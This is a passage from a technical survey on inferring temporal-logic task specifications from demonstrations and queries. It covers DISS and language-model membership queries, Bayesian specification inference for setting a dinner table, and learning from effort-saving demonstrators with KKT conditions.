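4. **Guess again.** DISS adds the new example to the others and returns to the first step, keeping track of the automaton with the lowest energy so far.

The arithmetic behind the second step is simple when the demonstrator makes only one choice. Let *Q* be the value of the demonstrator's move and *W* the combined value of all the alternatives. The surprise is ln(e^*Q* + e^*W*) − *Q*, and its derivative with respect to *W* is the probability of choosing an alternative. Lowering *W* therefore reduces the surprise most when the current guess assigns a high probability to alternatives the demonstrator didn't take.

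With several choices in a row, the effect can have the opposite sign. Suppose the demonstrator makes a move that, according to the current guess, the wind might turn into a failure. Accepting some of the paths that branch off afterward makes the move look less risky, and so less surprising. In that case DISS marks a rejected path as acceptable.

In the water example, the first guess might be "recharge and avoid lava". Under that guess, the robot's most surprising choice is not going straight from the water to the recharging tile. DISS provisionally labels *water, recharge* as unacceptable. If it also labels the completed demonstration, *water, drying, recharge*, as acceptable, the automaton with the drying rule is one of the simplest that fit these labels.

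These labels are guesses, and some will be wrong. DISS therefore uses simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes moves to a worse candidate but becomes less likely to do so as the search goes on. Every ten iterations, it also returns to one of the better sets of examples it has found, which may remove a wrong label and the automata inferred from it.

The search can go wrong when different moves have the same effect. In a corner, for example, "up" and "left" might both leave the robot where it is. If the demonstrator went up, DISS could treat "left" as a rejected alternative and mark as unacceptable a path that is effectively identical to the demonstration. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues propose treating all moves as equivalent until some candidate rule gives them different values.

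### One or two demonstrations on the grid

In the first experiment on the windy grid, the learner started with the rules that the robot must recharge and avoid lava. It received a single incomplete demonstration, in which the robot slipped into water, visited a drying tile and set off towards a recharging tile. In fewer than six iterations, DISS found a probable automaton that required the robot to dry off between entering water and recharging.

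In the second experiment, the learner started with no information about the task, and its hypotheses could be any automaton over the four colours. It received a completed version of the same demonstration and a second in which the robot went directly to its goal. DISS again learned that the robot must dry off before recharging. It also learned that touching lava means failure, and learning this rule caused a large drop in energy at 15 iterations.

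Neither demonstration touched lava, so a learner working from positive examples could have found only that lava never appeared. DISS could use the fact that a route through lava would have been shorter. If the current guess is just "recharge", the robot's longer route is surprising, and marking *lava, recharge* as unacceptable removes the surprise.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues compared DISS with two simpler searches. One tried automata in order of size, and the other worked like DISS but chose at random where to leave the demonstration. DISS reached low energies in far fewer iterations than either and found more good candidates. It took about six minutes per run in the first experiment and nine in the second, and spent most of that time computing a policy for each new automaton.

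The small number of demonstrations is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers gave the learner the map, the strength of the wind and the four colours that mattered. They also removed plain squares from the traces and collapsed repeated colours, which steered the search away from rules that involve counting. The learner couldn't estimate the demonstrator's competence from so few demonstrations, so the researchers fixed λ at 10. Assuming a success rate close to 80% gave nearly identical results.

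The demonstration also revealed the drying rule only by luck, because a gust blew the robot into the water, which happens on one move in 32. A robot that stays dry may take much the same route with or without the drying rule. If two rules lead to different behavior only after a gust at one particular step, there is about a 6% chance that two demonstrations will include that gust. A person who wanted to teach the rule could walk into the water on purpose, but the model assumes that demonstrators are only trying to satisfy the rule.

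### Why the learned automata were still wrong

The best automata that DISS found were not the true one. They differed mainly in which sequences they accepted after the robot had visited a certain tile. On this grid, with a planning horizon of 15 steps, reaching that tile effectively ended the run, so these differences had almost no effect, and many of the automata had exactly the same energy.

More iterations wouldn't necessarily help. A state that doesn't affect behaviour within 15 steps makes the automaton larger without making the demonstrations less surprising. Leaving it out therefore lowers the energy, even if the person's rule depends on that state.

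The extreme case is the grid without lava, where no demonstration can reveal the ban on lava. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues conclude more generally that, without other information, a learner can't distinguish two tasks that lead to highly correlated policies in the environment. Such tasks include rules that differ on many possible runs but rarely change what a competent demonstrator does.

### Letting a language model answer the questions

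People can often describe part of a rule in words. In the 2024 paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues combine such a description with demonstrations in a system called L\*LM. A language model uses the description to answer membership queries, such as whether *water, drying, recharge* is a positive example. It can write out its reasoning first, but the software restricts its final answer to "yes", "no" or "unsure".

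The researchers had found that asking the language model for the whole automaton at once produced structures with little connection to the task. With membership queries, an ordinary learning algorithm builds the automaton, so the result is always valid and fits the labelled examples. A cache stores every answer and known label so the language model can't contradict them later.

L\*LM runs inside the DISS loop. In each iteration, DISS supplies its conjectured examples, and the learner can send the language model up to 32 queries. The learner finds two of the smallest automata that fit all the labels and queries a trace on which they disagree. If the answer is "unsure", it queries another trace. DISS then analyses the demonstrations under the resulting automaton and conjectures a further example. The language model is not given the map, so only DISS can detect that a detour was surprising.

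The researchers added "unsure" because the model often wrote in its reasoning that it didn't know the answer, then gave one anyway. The learner treated these invented answers as facts, so the automaton gained features that neither the description nor the examples justified.

The main experiment repeated the task of learning everything from two demonstrations. It used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that newer ones have long since overtaken. Some runs received all three requirements in words, while others had "unknown" in place of the drying rule. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues reported these findings, with a few additions, in the final version of the paper in 2025:

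- **No questions.** This is DISS alone. It never found an automaton with energy as low as the true one's before the runs ended, so the 2021 search had beaten its rivals without getting all the way.
- **More questions.** The final energy tended to fall as the number of questions rose. Many runs found exactly the right automaton, and others found one that was almost impossible to distinguish from it on this grid.
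- **Full description.** Even with all three requirements in the prompt, the system needed 5 to 15 iterations to find a good automaton. The model made enough mistakes that the demonstrations still had to correct it.
- **Missing drying rule.** This had little effect when the learner asked only about traces that separated two candidates. It hurt considerably when the learner was L*.
- **"Unsure" allowed.** Results clearly improved, above all for L*.

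L* suffered more because it queries traces to fill in transitions, many of which don't matter for the task. Each such query gives the language model another chance to invent an answer, and a wrong answer can add a needless state. The version of L* in this experiment also couldn't use "unsure" answers and counted them as "no". Its results still improved, so counting "unsure" as "no" apparently did less damage than an invented answer.

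The missing rule was also fairly easy to guess. The prompt still described the tiles as water, drying and recharging tiles, and it is common sense to dry off before touching electricity. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues say this kind of knowledge could also mislead the learner about a rule that is subtle or counterintuitive. They expect demonstrations to correct the learner in such cases, but they didn't test a counterintuitive rule.

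### How often the answers are wrong

In a second experiment in the 2025 version, without demonstrations, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo answered 30 membership queries about each of the seven Tomita languages, using a description in words and some labelled examples. The error rate ranged from 3% to 100%, with a median of 33%. Every answer was wrong for two of the languages. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the models must have been making some systematic error.

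Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues report that letting models answer "unsure" cut the error rate by up to 10%, but the option looks less useful in their detailed counts. The number of wrong answers was the same with and without it in all seven languages. The rate fell only because the models answered "unsure" one to three times per language, which increased the total number of answers. So on these tests, the models rarely answered "unsure" where they would otherwise have been wrong.

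Newer models would probably do much better on such short strings of ones and zeros, but they still couldn't read a requirement that the description omits. They could only report uncertainty or guess from common sense.

The researchers also had the language model write a program to answer each question, but this never led to an adequate automaton. In one sample, GPT-4o received a list of labelled examples and the description without the drying rule. Its program checked for lava and recharging, looked the trace up in the list, and returned "unsure" for everything else. Without the "unsure" option, its program accepted *water, recharge*, even though the prompt listed that trace as unacceptable.

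### Successors in 2026

Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026), in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, treat a language model as a teacher whose errors, like those in the experiments by Ye and colleagues, are persistent. They asked GPT-4o-mini 30 times whether each of a set of binary strings represented a number divisible by three. For several strings it was wrong more often than right. In such cases, repeating the question and taking the majority answer makes an error more likely. If the model is right 40% of the time, the majority of five answers is right only 32% of the time, and this percentage falls towards zero as the number of answers grows.

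To decide whether two traces lead to the same state, the CAPAL algorithm adds many continuations to both and counts how often the teacher's verdicts differ, so it doesn't rely on any single answer. Suppose the teacher gets 10% of answers wrong. Even if the two traces lead to the same state, the verdicts will differ whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. CAPAL treats the traces as different only if the disagreement exceeds this level by more than chance would explain. With 100 continuations and a 5% significance level, the allowance for chance is at most another 14 percentage points.

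This test will treat two states as the same if they disagree on only a few continuations, so CAPAL relies on counterexamples to separate them. Chen and colleagues prove that CAPAL finds the right automaton if a perfect teacher answers its equivalence queries. CAPAL needs no demonstrations, but a perfect teacher is a stronger requirement. A simulator can act as the teacher if somebody has already built the rule into it, which isn't possible if the rule exists only in a person's head.

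CAPAL can also have the language model write one program from the description and use it to answer all the queries. According to Chen and colleagues, this lowers the error rate and requires only one call to the model. Writing a program from a complete description is much easier than in the earlier cases where generated programs failed. L\*LM requested programs in the middle of a dialogue about individual traces, and the sample programs came from a description with a requirement missing.

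*CEDAR* (2026) uses CAPAL for tasks that an agent carries out in an environment, and replaces the perfect teacher with trial runs. The agent follows the shortest path to an accepting state of the current automaton. If it can't find a path that works, or if it reaches an accepting state without achieving the intended goal, the recorded trace becomes a counterexample. Learning ends when a run succeeds. These trials can correct systematic errors by the language model, but they test only the routes the agent takes. If the current automaton required only recharging and the shortest path stayed dry, the run would succeed and the automaton would still lack the drying rule.

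## Inferring how to set a dinner table

In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Ankit Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018) estimate a probability for each candidate LTL rule, which shows how close the other candidates came to the best guess. (A different Shah led the study of preference queries.) They tested their method, Bayesian specification inference, on people setting a dinner table. Unlike DISS, it needs no map of the environment or model of the routes the demonstrator could have taken, only the traces, a list of propositions and a fairly narrow rule class.

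### Rules built from three templates

Every rule in the class is a set of clauses that must all hold. The clauses come from three templates:

- "Always", or G(p). For example, the demonstrator's wrists must always stay clear of the centrepiece.
- "Eventually", or c → F(p). If the menu includes dessert, a dessert spoon must at some point be on the table.
- "Before", or c → (not q U p). If the meal needs a large plate, the small plate must stay off the table until the large one is on it.

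The condition c depends on the menu and stays fixed during a demonstration. The researchers supply the propositions, so the learner only chooses the clauses. With eight pieces of tableware and one centrepiece, there can still be about 200 million possible rules. The class also excludes many rules. It doesn't allow "or" between clauses, and it can't express the robot's drying rule. The nearest clause, "don't recharge until you have visited a drying tile", would also make a dry robot visit a drying tile before recharging.

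Before seeing any demonstrations, the learner gives each rule a prior probability. Each "always" or "eventually" clause is in the rule with probability 0.8. For the order, Shah and colleagues tried three priors:

- The sequence prior assumes that the rule fixes one complete order.
- The chain prior shuffles the items and cuts the sequence after each item with probability 0.3. Order then matters only within each piece.
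- The tree prior lets one item precede several others whose order is free, such as "plate before both bowl and fork". Chains can't express this.

Suppose a meal needs a plate, a bowl and a fork, all of which must go on the table. The chain prior gives each of the six rules that fix the whole order a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 / 6, or about 8%. Each of the six rules that fix the order of only one pair, such as "plate before fork", gets 7%, and the rule that allows any order gets 9%.

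### Why repetition favours the strictest rule

Suppose that demonstrators are equally likely to choose any order their rule allows, and that the learner sees *plate, bowl, fork*. This demonstration has a probability of 1 under the rule that fixes the whole order, 1/3 under "plate before fork", which allows three orders, and 1/6 under "any order", which allows six. Three identical demonstrations are therefore 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as likely under the strict rule as under "plate before fork", and 216 times as likely as under "any order". Cognitive scientists call this advantage of stricter rules the size principle, following work by Joshua Tenenbaum.

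Multiplying these likelihoods by the chain prior and rescaling gives the posterior, the probability of each rule after the demonstrations:

| Demonstrations of *plate, bowl, fork* | Likelihood of the full order relative to "plate before fork" | Posterior probability of the full order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 | 3 | 49% |
| 3 | 27 | 91% |
| 5 | 243 | 98.9% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 99.996% |

Now suppose the person cares only about putting the plate down before the fork, and places the bowl second out of habit. The learner sees the same demonstrations, so each repetition still triples the odds in favour of a rule the person isn't following. After ten dinners, the learner is almost certain of that rule.

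The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the person chooses a new order every time. If the person chose one order and kept to it, the first demonstration would favour the full order by three to one and the other nine would add no evidence. Daikon had a similar problem when it counted one array about eleven times. More demonstrations help only if they vary, and a single dinner set in the order *plate, fork, bowl* would be strong evidence against the full order.

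### Counting clauses instead of orders

Counting the behaviours that a rule allows is hard in general, so Shah and colleagues count the rule's clauses instead. They assume that random behaviour satisfies each clause independently with probability 1/2, and so satisfies a rule with *N* clauses with probability 1/2^*N*. Among rules that a demonstration satisfies, each extra clause therefore doubles the demonstration's likelihood. This agrees with the maximum-entropy likelihood from the previous section if the demonstrator almost always succeeds and the assumption about clauses holds.

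The assumption fails for orders because the clauses overlap. The full order of three items has three "before" clauses, one for each pair, but "plate before bowl" and "bowl before fork" already imply "plate before fork". The method therefore favours the full order over "plate before fork" by four to one per demonstration instead of three to one, and by 64 to one after three demonstrations. The error grows quickly with the number of items. A fixed order of eight items has 28 such clauses, so the method favours it over "any order" by about 268 million to one per demonstration, when the correct ratio is 40,320 to one if people choose evenly.

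Shah and colleagues set the penalty for a broken rule so that one violation would cancel four demonstrations that satisfy the rule.

The learner can't score 200 million rules one by one, so it uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the rule class. At each step, it proposes another rule and compares that rule's probability, given the demonstrations, with the current one's. It always moves to a more probable rule, but it has only a 1 in 27 chance of moving to one that is, for example, 27 times less probable. The share of steps the walk spends at each rule estimates that rule's probability, so a rule it never reaches gets an estimate of zero, even if it is the true one. Shah and colleagues used 10,000 samples and discarded the first 100. This took about 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50.

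### Simulated routes and real tables

Shah and colleagues measured agreement with the true rule by dividing the number of clauses the two rules share by the number that appear in either. A score of 1 means the rules are the same. This score penalizes overly strict rules only lightly. If the true rule is "place all three dishes, plate before fork" and the learner returns a rule that also fixes the full order, the two rules share four of six clauses and the score is 0.67, although the learned rule forbids two of the three acceptable orders.

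In simulations, an agent visited four or five points on a plane while avoiding threats that moved between demonstrations. The researchers varied how much of the order the rule fixed:

- **A complete order of four points.** The likelihood that favours restrictive rules did better than one that treated all satisfied rules alike, which tended to choose simple, uninformative rules. The chain prior eventually recovered the exact rule, while the tree prior still hadn't after 30 demonstrations.
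- **Three of five points in order.** With ten or more demonstrations, the true rule was among the five most probable under both priors.
- **No order.** With ten or more demonstrations, the true rule was the most probable one under both priors.

Six participants gave 71 demonstrations of setting the dinner table, and a motion-capture system tracked their wrists and eight pieces of tableware. The true rule was to keep clear of the centrepiece, place every piece the meal needed, and put down the large plate, the small plate and the bowl in that order, because they were stacked. Under the chain prior, the true rule was among the five most probable for every amount of training data. Shah and colleagues report agreement above 90% both here and in the simulations.

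The tree prior led to rules with ordering requirements that nobody had asked for. Even with all 71 demonstrations, its most probable rule also required the fork to be placed before the spoon. Only four demonstrations broke this clause, but that is weaker evidence than it seems because all 71 came from six people. If each person had a fixed habit, equally likely to be fork first or spoon first, all six would put the fork first one time in 64. The clause also holds automatically whenever someone places a fork and the meal needs no spoon.

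Shah and colleagues note that extra ordering constraints don't lead to incorrect behaviour, since a robot that puts the fork first still sets the table properly. The constraints would matter if the robot used the rule to judge or correct somebody else's work. They would also matter if the fork were still in the dishwasher, because the robot would have to wait for it before placing a spoon that was within reach.

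### What unacceptable examples add

*Supervised Bayesian specification inference from demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to traces labelled unacceptable. Such a trace is strong evidence against any rule that allows it, so it helps to eliminate rules that are too permissive but does little against rules that are too strict. For example, the full order and "plate before fork" both forbid *fork, bowl, plate*, so if somebody rejects that trace, the likelihood favours the looser rule by only 5%. To correct a habit that the learner has mistaken for a rule, the person has to accept a run that departs from the habit.

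The new test used 24 simulated air-combat exercises. An expert acting as mission commander judged whether each had met three objectives, and the learner had to predict these judgments. The researchers compared the learner with several neural networks, the best of which was a transformer. They trained first on a mixture of successes and failures, then on successes alone. The F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 1, and both missed cases and false alarms lower it.

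| Objective | F1 after mixed training: Bayesian method | F1 after mixed training: transformer | Failures detected after training on successes: Bayesian method | Failures detected after training on successes: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain air superiority | 0.67 | 0.86 | 63% | 0% |
| Destroy the target | 0.71 | 0.75 | 100% | 0% |
| Lose at most 25% of friendly aircraft | 0.88 | 0.83 | 63% | 0% |

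After training on successes alone, the transformer predicted success every time. The Bayesian method could still detect failures because its templates and its preference for restrictive rules let it infer what counts as failure without seeing any examples. It also classified some successes as failures. For air superiority, its F1 score was 0.44, below the 0.50 that the transformer got by always predicting success. The Bayesian method scored higher after training on both successes and failures, but the two experiments used different test missions, so the difference doesn't measure how much the failures helped.

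Negative examples didn't remove every misattributed clause either. With all 24 missions as training data, the most probable rule for "lose at most 25% of friendly aircraft" also required the friendly side to shoot down 75% of the enemy fighters and release its weapons. Neither is part of the objective, but both usually happened in missions that met it.

### Planning for several rules at once

A robot that has a probability for each rule can act without picking one. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) describes a learner that has only seen someone put the dishes down before the cutlery. The order may be a coincidence or a social convention, but putting the dishes down first is acceptable either way.

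They propose four goals for such a robot. It can try to satisfy the most probable rule, as many rules as possible, or just enough of the most probable rules to reach a chosen total probability. The fourth goal, "minimum regret", is to maximize the total probability of the rules the robot satisfies minus that of the rules it breaks. Suppose the robot is 70% sure that it only has to place a bowl and 30% sure that a plate must come first. Placing the bowl alone scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while placing the plate and then the bowl satisfies both rules and scores 1.

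The researchers tested three of these goals with the dinner-table posterior from 30 demonstrations, the one with the most uncertainty. It contained 25 rules and agreed with the true rule by 85% on average, but the true rule was only the fourth most probable. Of the 40,320 possible orders for eight pieces, 6,720 are correct. Each policy set a simulated table 20,000 times:

| What the robot tried to satisfy | Rules considered | Runs that broke the true rule | Different orders used |
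|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable rule | 1 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Rules covering 70% of the probability | 3 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Rules covering 90% of the probability | 4 | 5 | 4,253 |
| All rules, by minimum regret | 25 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most probable rule lacked one of the true order clauses, so a robot that relied on it made errors about half the time. Adding the next two most probable rules removed nearly all the errors. The results were similar on a real robot arm, which broke the true rule in 8 of 20 runs when it used the most probable rule and in none when it used the other policies.

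But the cautious policies produce less variety, since they also obey clauses that are probably false. Their caution works only if some run satisfies all the serious candidates. In another of the paper's examples, two rules with a combined probability of 20% forbid going to a place that a third rule, with a probability of 80%, requires. Satisfying as many rules as possible means ignoring the 80% rule, while minimizing regret means ignoring the other two. Minimum regret also doesn't account for how bad a violation would be, so it would lead to the same choice even if the 20% rules were there to prevent an injury.

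### Trying the doubtful order

A robot that always obeys the extra clauses to be safe never learns whether the person intended them. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), the robot instead performs the run whose probability of being acceptable is closest to 50%, then asks the person whether it was acceptable.

In the three-dish example, after three identical demonstrations, the best orders to ask about are *plate, fork, bowl* and *bowl, plate, fork*. The learner gives each only a 6% chance of being acceptable, but the answers about the other orders are even more predictable. If the person accepts either of these two, that one answer outweighs all the repeated demonstrations.

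The method works against this by scoring an accepted query with the same formula as a demonstration. If two rules both allow the run, the score favours the stricter one. That makes sense for a demonstration, where the person chose the run from those the rule allows. But the robot chose the run in a query, and the person would accept it under either rule, so the answer should favour neither.

The simulations used 200 random rules for each number of queries from one to six, and the learner started with two demonstrations. Well-chosen queries brought the learner closer to the true rule than the same number of further demonstrations or of queries about random runs. Learning from demonstrations alone could make the learner confident in a wrong rule. Shah and colleagues suggest that identical demonstrations caused this, and call it confirmation bias.

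They also had 27 people use two demonstrations and three queries to teach a real robot to set a table, 15 in person and 12 by remote control. The robot set the table correctly in all three test runs for every participant. The most probable rule was exactly right for 14 of the 21 people who taught a task in which every object had to be placed. It was right for only two of the six who taught a task in which the fork and knife were optional and the small plate was forbidden. No group taught the robot with demonstrations alone, so the study doesn't show how much the queries contributed.

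The 2026 survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* still cites the 2018 method as an example of learning LTL from demonstrations, but some newer learners, such as the one by Fahim and colleagues, don't use probabilities. In simulated environments, Roy and Huang's learner needed only 2.5 questions on average after its ten initial traces. A repeated demonstration removes nothing from its list of candidate formulas, so repeating a habit can't make a false rule seem more likely. But a single wrong verdict permanently removes the true rule, whereas later evidence can correct a posterior.

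### Rearranging the environment

The learner can also get more varied demonstrations by changing the setting. *Efficient Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Human Demonstrations using Experiment Design* (Sobti, Shome and Kavraki, 2023) builds on the 2018 method. Its program finds the order clauses with the most support so far, reverses as many as it can without contradiction, and places the goals so that a short path reaches them in the reversed order. Someone who has no rule about the order will probably take the short path, so a detour that keeps the old order is much stronger evidence of a rule than another repetition.

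Twenty university students steered a simulated robot to four coloured diamonds while avoiding two rectangles. Each student received one of four rules in plain words and gave ten demonstrations under each of three conditions: an unchanged layout, random layouts and layouts the program chose. That made 600 demonstrations in all.

When the rule fixed the complete order, all three conditions worked well, since there was only one order to show. When the rule left the order free, people given the same layout each time tended to repeat the same order, and the learner inferred an order that didn't exist. Random layouts helped considerably, and the chosen layouts helped even more. When the rule required only that blue come before green, the learner again failed to infer it with the unchanged layout, made slow progress with random layouts, and inferred it within ten demonstrations with the chosen ones.

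The method relies on people preferring short paths, and the recorded routes mostly support this. On a dinner table, where every piece is within arm's reach, the wrong order may take so little extra effort that people follow their habit anyway.

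## Learning from demonstrators who save effort

A demonstrator who avoids unnecessary effort can reveal a rule with a single detour. Suppose the demonstrator starts at position 0 on a line and has to finish at 1. If they first walk to −1, the trip has length 3 instead of 1, and a rule that requires a visit to −1 explains the extra distance. A rule that requires only a visit to −0.7 doesn't explain the full detour, because the demonstrator could have turned back sooner and walked 2.4. The rule can't require a visit to −2 either, because the demonstrator never goes that far.

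Every trip from 0 to 1 passes through 0.5, so the agent would make the same trip whether or not the rule required a visit to 0.5, and repeating it a hundred times would add no information. In general, a rule that takes no extra effort to obey doesn't change the behaviour of someone who is only saving effort, so it can't be inferred from that behaviour.

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, study robots that learn from demonstrators who minimise an objective, such as path length, while obeying an LTL rule. A journal version, *Learning temporal logic formulas from suboptimal demonstrations* (2021), extends the work. These demonstrators take an optimal or near-optimal route, whereas the maximum-entropy demonstrator spreads its choices over all the acceptable routes.

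The learner sees only successful demonstrations. The robot moves through continuous space, so a proposition such as "at the coffee machine" means that the robot is inside a region, usually a box. Depending on the experiment, the learner has to find the formula, the edges of the boxes, the cost function, or all three.

### How much to assume about the demonstrator

Chou and colleagues illustrate their assumptions with two regions, A and B, and the rule "visit A, then B". The weakest assumption is that the demonstrated path is feasible, meaning that it obeys the rule. This excludes very few candidate rules. Even the formula "true" remains possible, because every path satisfies it.

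Local optimality also requires that no small change to the path would reduce the effort, as long as the path stays inside and outside the same regions at the same moments. This helps locate the edges of the regions. It doesn't narrow down the formula in this example, because it only compares paths that make the same visits, which can't show whether the demonstrator needed to make them.

A further assumption, "spec-optimality", is that the demonstrator makes no effort the formula doesn't require. Suppose the path visits both A and B but just touches the edge of A, so the demonstrator could have shortened it by missing A slightly. The learner then rejects any candidate formula that would still hold without the visit to A. This excludes "visit A or B", since visiting B would have been enough. The learner can also test removing several visits at once. "Visit both regions or neither" passes when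 the learner removes one visit at a time, because visiting only one region would violate it, but fails when the learner removes both.

Global optimality means that no acceptable path of any kind takes less effort. If the demonstrator went to A first although starting with B would have been shorter, the learner can reject the rule "visit A and B in any order". The learner can't reject it under spec-optimality, which only covers paths close to the demonstration, because reversing the order requires a quite different route.

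| Assumption | Rules left if A-then-B was the shortest order | Rules left if B-then-A would have been shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible, or also locally optimal | no rule; A or B; A and B; A then B | no rule; A or B; A and B; A then B |
| Spec-optimal | A and B; A then B | A and B; A then B |
| Globally optimal | A and B; A then B | A then B |

Chou and colleagues prove that assuming a demonstrator is closer to optimal never enlarges the set of rules that fit the demonstrations. But even a perfect demonstrator can't show that the rule requires a particular order if that order is also the shortest.

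People are rarely perfect, so the method can instead assume that the demonstration takes at most 1 + δ times as much effort as the easiest acceptable path. The learner then rejects a rule only if it permits a path that takes less than the demonstration's effort divided by 1 + δ. On the line, the trip of length 3 excludes "no rule" only if δ is below 2, because 3/(1 + δ) must be greater than 1.

### Finding the edge of a region

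The learner locates the edges with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard tool from optimisation. Suppose the learner knows that the agent on the line must go at least as far left as some point θ before finishing at 1, but doesn't know θ. A trip that turns back at a point *x* to the left of 0 has length 1 − 2*x*. The KKT conditions attach a number λ, called a multiplier, to the requirement *x* ≤ θ. They then demand four things:

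1. The trip obeys the rule, so *x* ≤ θ.
2. The multiplier isn't negative, so λ ≥ 0.
3. The multiplier is zero unless the trip is exactly at the boundary, so λ(*x* − θ) = 0.
4. No small change lowers the cost without breaking the rule, so −2 + λ = 0. Here −2 is the rate at which the length changes as *x* moves to the right.

The fourth condition gives λ = 2. The third condition then gives θ = *x*, so an agent that turned back at −1 must have had its boundary at −1.

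If the required stop is between 0 and 1, moving it doesn't change the length of the trip, so the rate in the fourth condition is 0 and λ is also 0. The third condition then holds wherever the boundary is, so the learner can't use the calculation to locate the boundary or tell whether it exists.

In an earlier paper, *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020), Chou and colleagues applied these conditions to constraints that hold at all times. With an LTL rule, the learner also has to determine when the path had to be inside or outside each region. It passes the whole problem to a solver that handles yes-or-no and numerical unknowns together. If no boundary meets the conditions exactly, the solver looks for the one that comes closest.

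Several boxes may fit the same demonstrations, since a path often touches only one side or corner of a box. The learner therefore finds the points inside every fitting box and the points outside all of them. To test whether a point is inside every fitting box, it uses the solver to search for one that excludes the point. If there is none, the point is certainly inside. A robot that must visit the region can aim for the points that are certainly inside, and a robot that must avoid it can stay among those that are certainly outside.

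This is safe because the true box is one of the boxes that fit, so it contains every point that they all contain. The proof requires the learner to know the formula and the cost, the demonstrations to be locally optimal, and the region to have the assumed shape. A very wasteful demonstrator could therefore mislead the learner about where the edges are.

Chou and colleagues compared their KKT method with TeLEx, which searches for a formula that the data satisfy as tightly as possible. In a small test, the demonstrator left the straight path to visit a box. The KKT method recovered the box exactly. TeLEx returned different boxes on different runs, all of which fit the data tightly, because it doesn't account for the reason for the detour.

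### Searching for a cheaper path

Checking global optimality directly would mean comparing the demonstration with every other path. The learner instead proposes rules and tries to refute them:

1. It finds a formula of the current size that the demonstrations satisfy, along with suitable regions if it doesn't know them.
2. A planner looks for a path that satisfies this formula and costs less than the demonstration divided by 1 + δ.
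3. If the planner finds one, the learner marks that path as unacceptable and looks for another formula. If no formula of this size is left, it allows a larger one.
4. If the planner finds no cheaper path for any of the demonstrations, the learner returns the formula.

Like DISS, the method generates negative examples, but here they follow from the assumptions. If the easier path had been acceptable, a demonstrator whose effort is within the stated factor of the minimum would not have taken a path that required so much more.

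Chou and colleagues prove that this search returns the shortest formula that makes the demonstrations optimal, if the class contains one. The proof assumes a planner that always finds a path that takes less effort when one exists. For complicated robots, they used a faster planner that can miss some of these paths, so the search could accept a wrong formula.

Because the learner prefers short formulas, it also tends to leave out requirements that take the demonstrator no extra effort to meet. Adding one makes the formula longer without explaining any of the demonstrator's effort. Under the subset principle, the learner would instead keep any restriction that fits the demonstrations.

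If δ is too small, the planner may find an acceptable path with a cost below the limit, and the learner will reject the true rule; if δ is too large, the learner will fail to reject weaker rules. Chou and colleagues propose estimating δ from repeated demonstrations by fitting a curve to their costs and extrapolating to the lowest possible cost. In a test with 25 demonstrations, the lowest demonstrated cost was 3.274 and the true minimum was 3.25. The method estimated the minimum at 3.248, which gave a δ of 0.008 when the correct value was 0.007. The method treats the person's inefficiency as random, so someone who made the same unnecessary detour every time would look more efficient than they were.

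δ often affects the formula less than it affects the edges of the regions. The best paths for many formulas take equal effort, so the candidates fall into a few groups with gaps in effort between them. A moderate error in δ doesn't change the formula if the limit stays in the same gap.

### Coffee, drinks and groceries

In the first of the larger tests, a robot had to fetch a mug, go to the coffee machine and then go to a goal, while avoiding two obstacles. From one demonstration, the learner found everything except that the robot had to reach the coffee machine before the goal, because the shortest path on that floor plan passed the coffee machine first anyway. Chou and colleagues added a demonstration from a second floor plan, where the robot had to double back to reach the coffee machine before the goal. The learner's first guess allowed any order, but the planner found a path that satisfied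 this guess and was shorter than the demonstration, so the learner rejected it and made a second guess, which was exactly right.

The second floor plan worked because following the missing part of the rule took extra effort there. Sobti and colleagues' program chose its layouts for a similar reason, but Chou and colleagues don't have a method for choosing the next environment.

Another test used two human demonstrations, recorded in virtual reality, of a robot arm preparing a drink. The arm had to press a button on a tap, grasp a cup and take it to a customer, keeping the cup upright after grasping it. The researchers set δ to 0.7, so a path had to require less than 59% of the demonstration's effort to refute a formula. The learner found the true formula on its third guess, and each guess took about 30 minutes.

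Both demonstrations also passed through a region where the robot could have handed over the cup. The learner correctly left this region out of the rule it inferred. But passing through the region took no extra effort, so the demonstrations could have looked the same if the true rule had required it, and the learner would still have had no reason to include it.

The final test used a real robot arm. In virtual reality, a person demonstrated once how to put a can of soup in a box, deliver the box upright, and then deliver a packet of crackers elsewhere. There were 15 propositions, nine of them irrelevant. In five minutes, the learner rejected 13 formulas and then returned the true one. The robot used this formula to plan the task in a room with different furniture and with the objects in different places.

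This result depended on two kinds of help from the researchers. To speed up the search, they fixed how many operators of each kind the formula could use: four "and"s, four of a purpose-built operator for "whenever this, also that", one for order and one "eventually". The true formula needs exactly these operators except the separate "eventually". They also added a small penalty for holding objects to the cost function. Without it, picking up an object already within reach might have added almost nothing to the total, and the learner would have had little evidence that the pickup was necessary.

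### When the cost is also unknown

Someone may take a detour because they follow a rule or because they find the direct route unusually tiring. Suppose someone walks around a lawn, and the way round is one and a half times as long as the way across. They may have a rule against walking on grass, or they may find each step on grass twice as tiring. Only a different lawn could distinguish these explanations. If the way round were three times as long, a person with the rule would still take it, but a person who finds grass tiring would walk across.

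If the cost function is unknown, the learner chooses weights for it along with a formula, then searches for lower-cost paths using those weights. If no formula passes, it excludes these weights and others close to them and tries again. There are infinitely many possible weights, so the procedure may never finish. If it finishes, the weights and formula together make the demonstrations optimal, but they may differ from the person's own.

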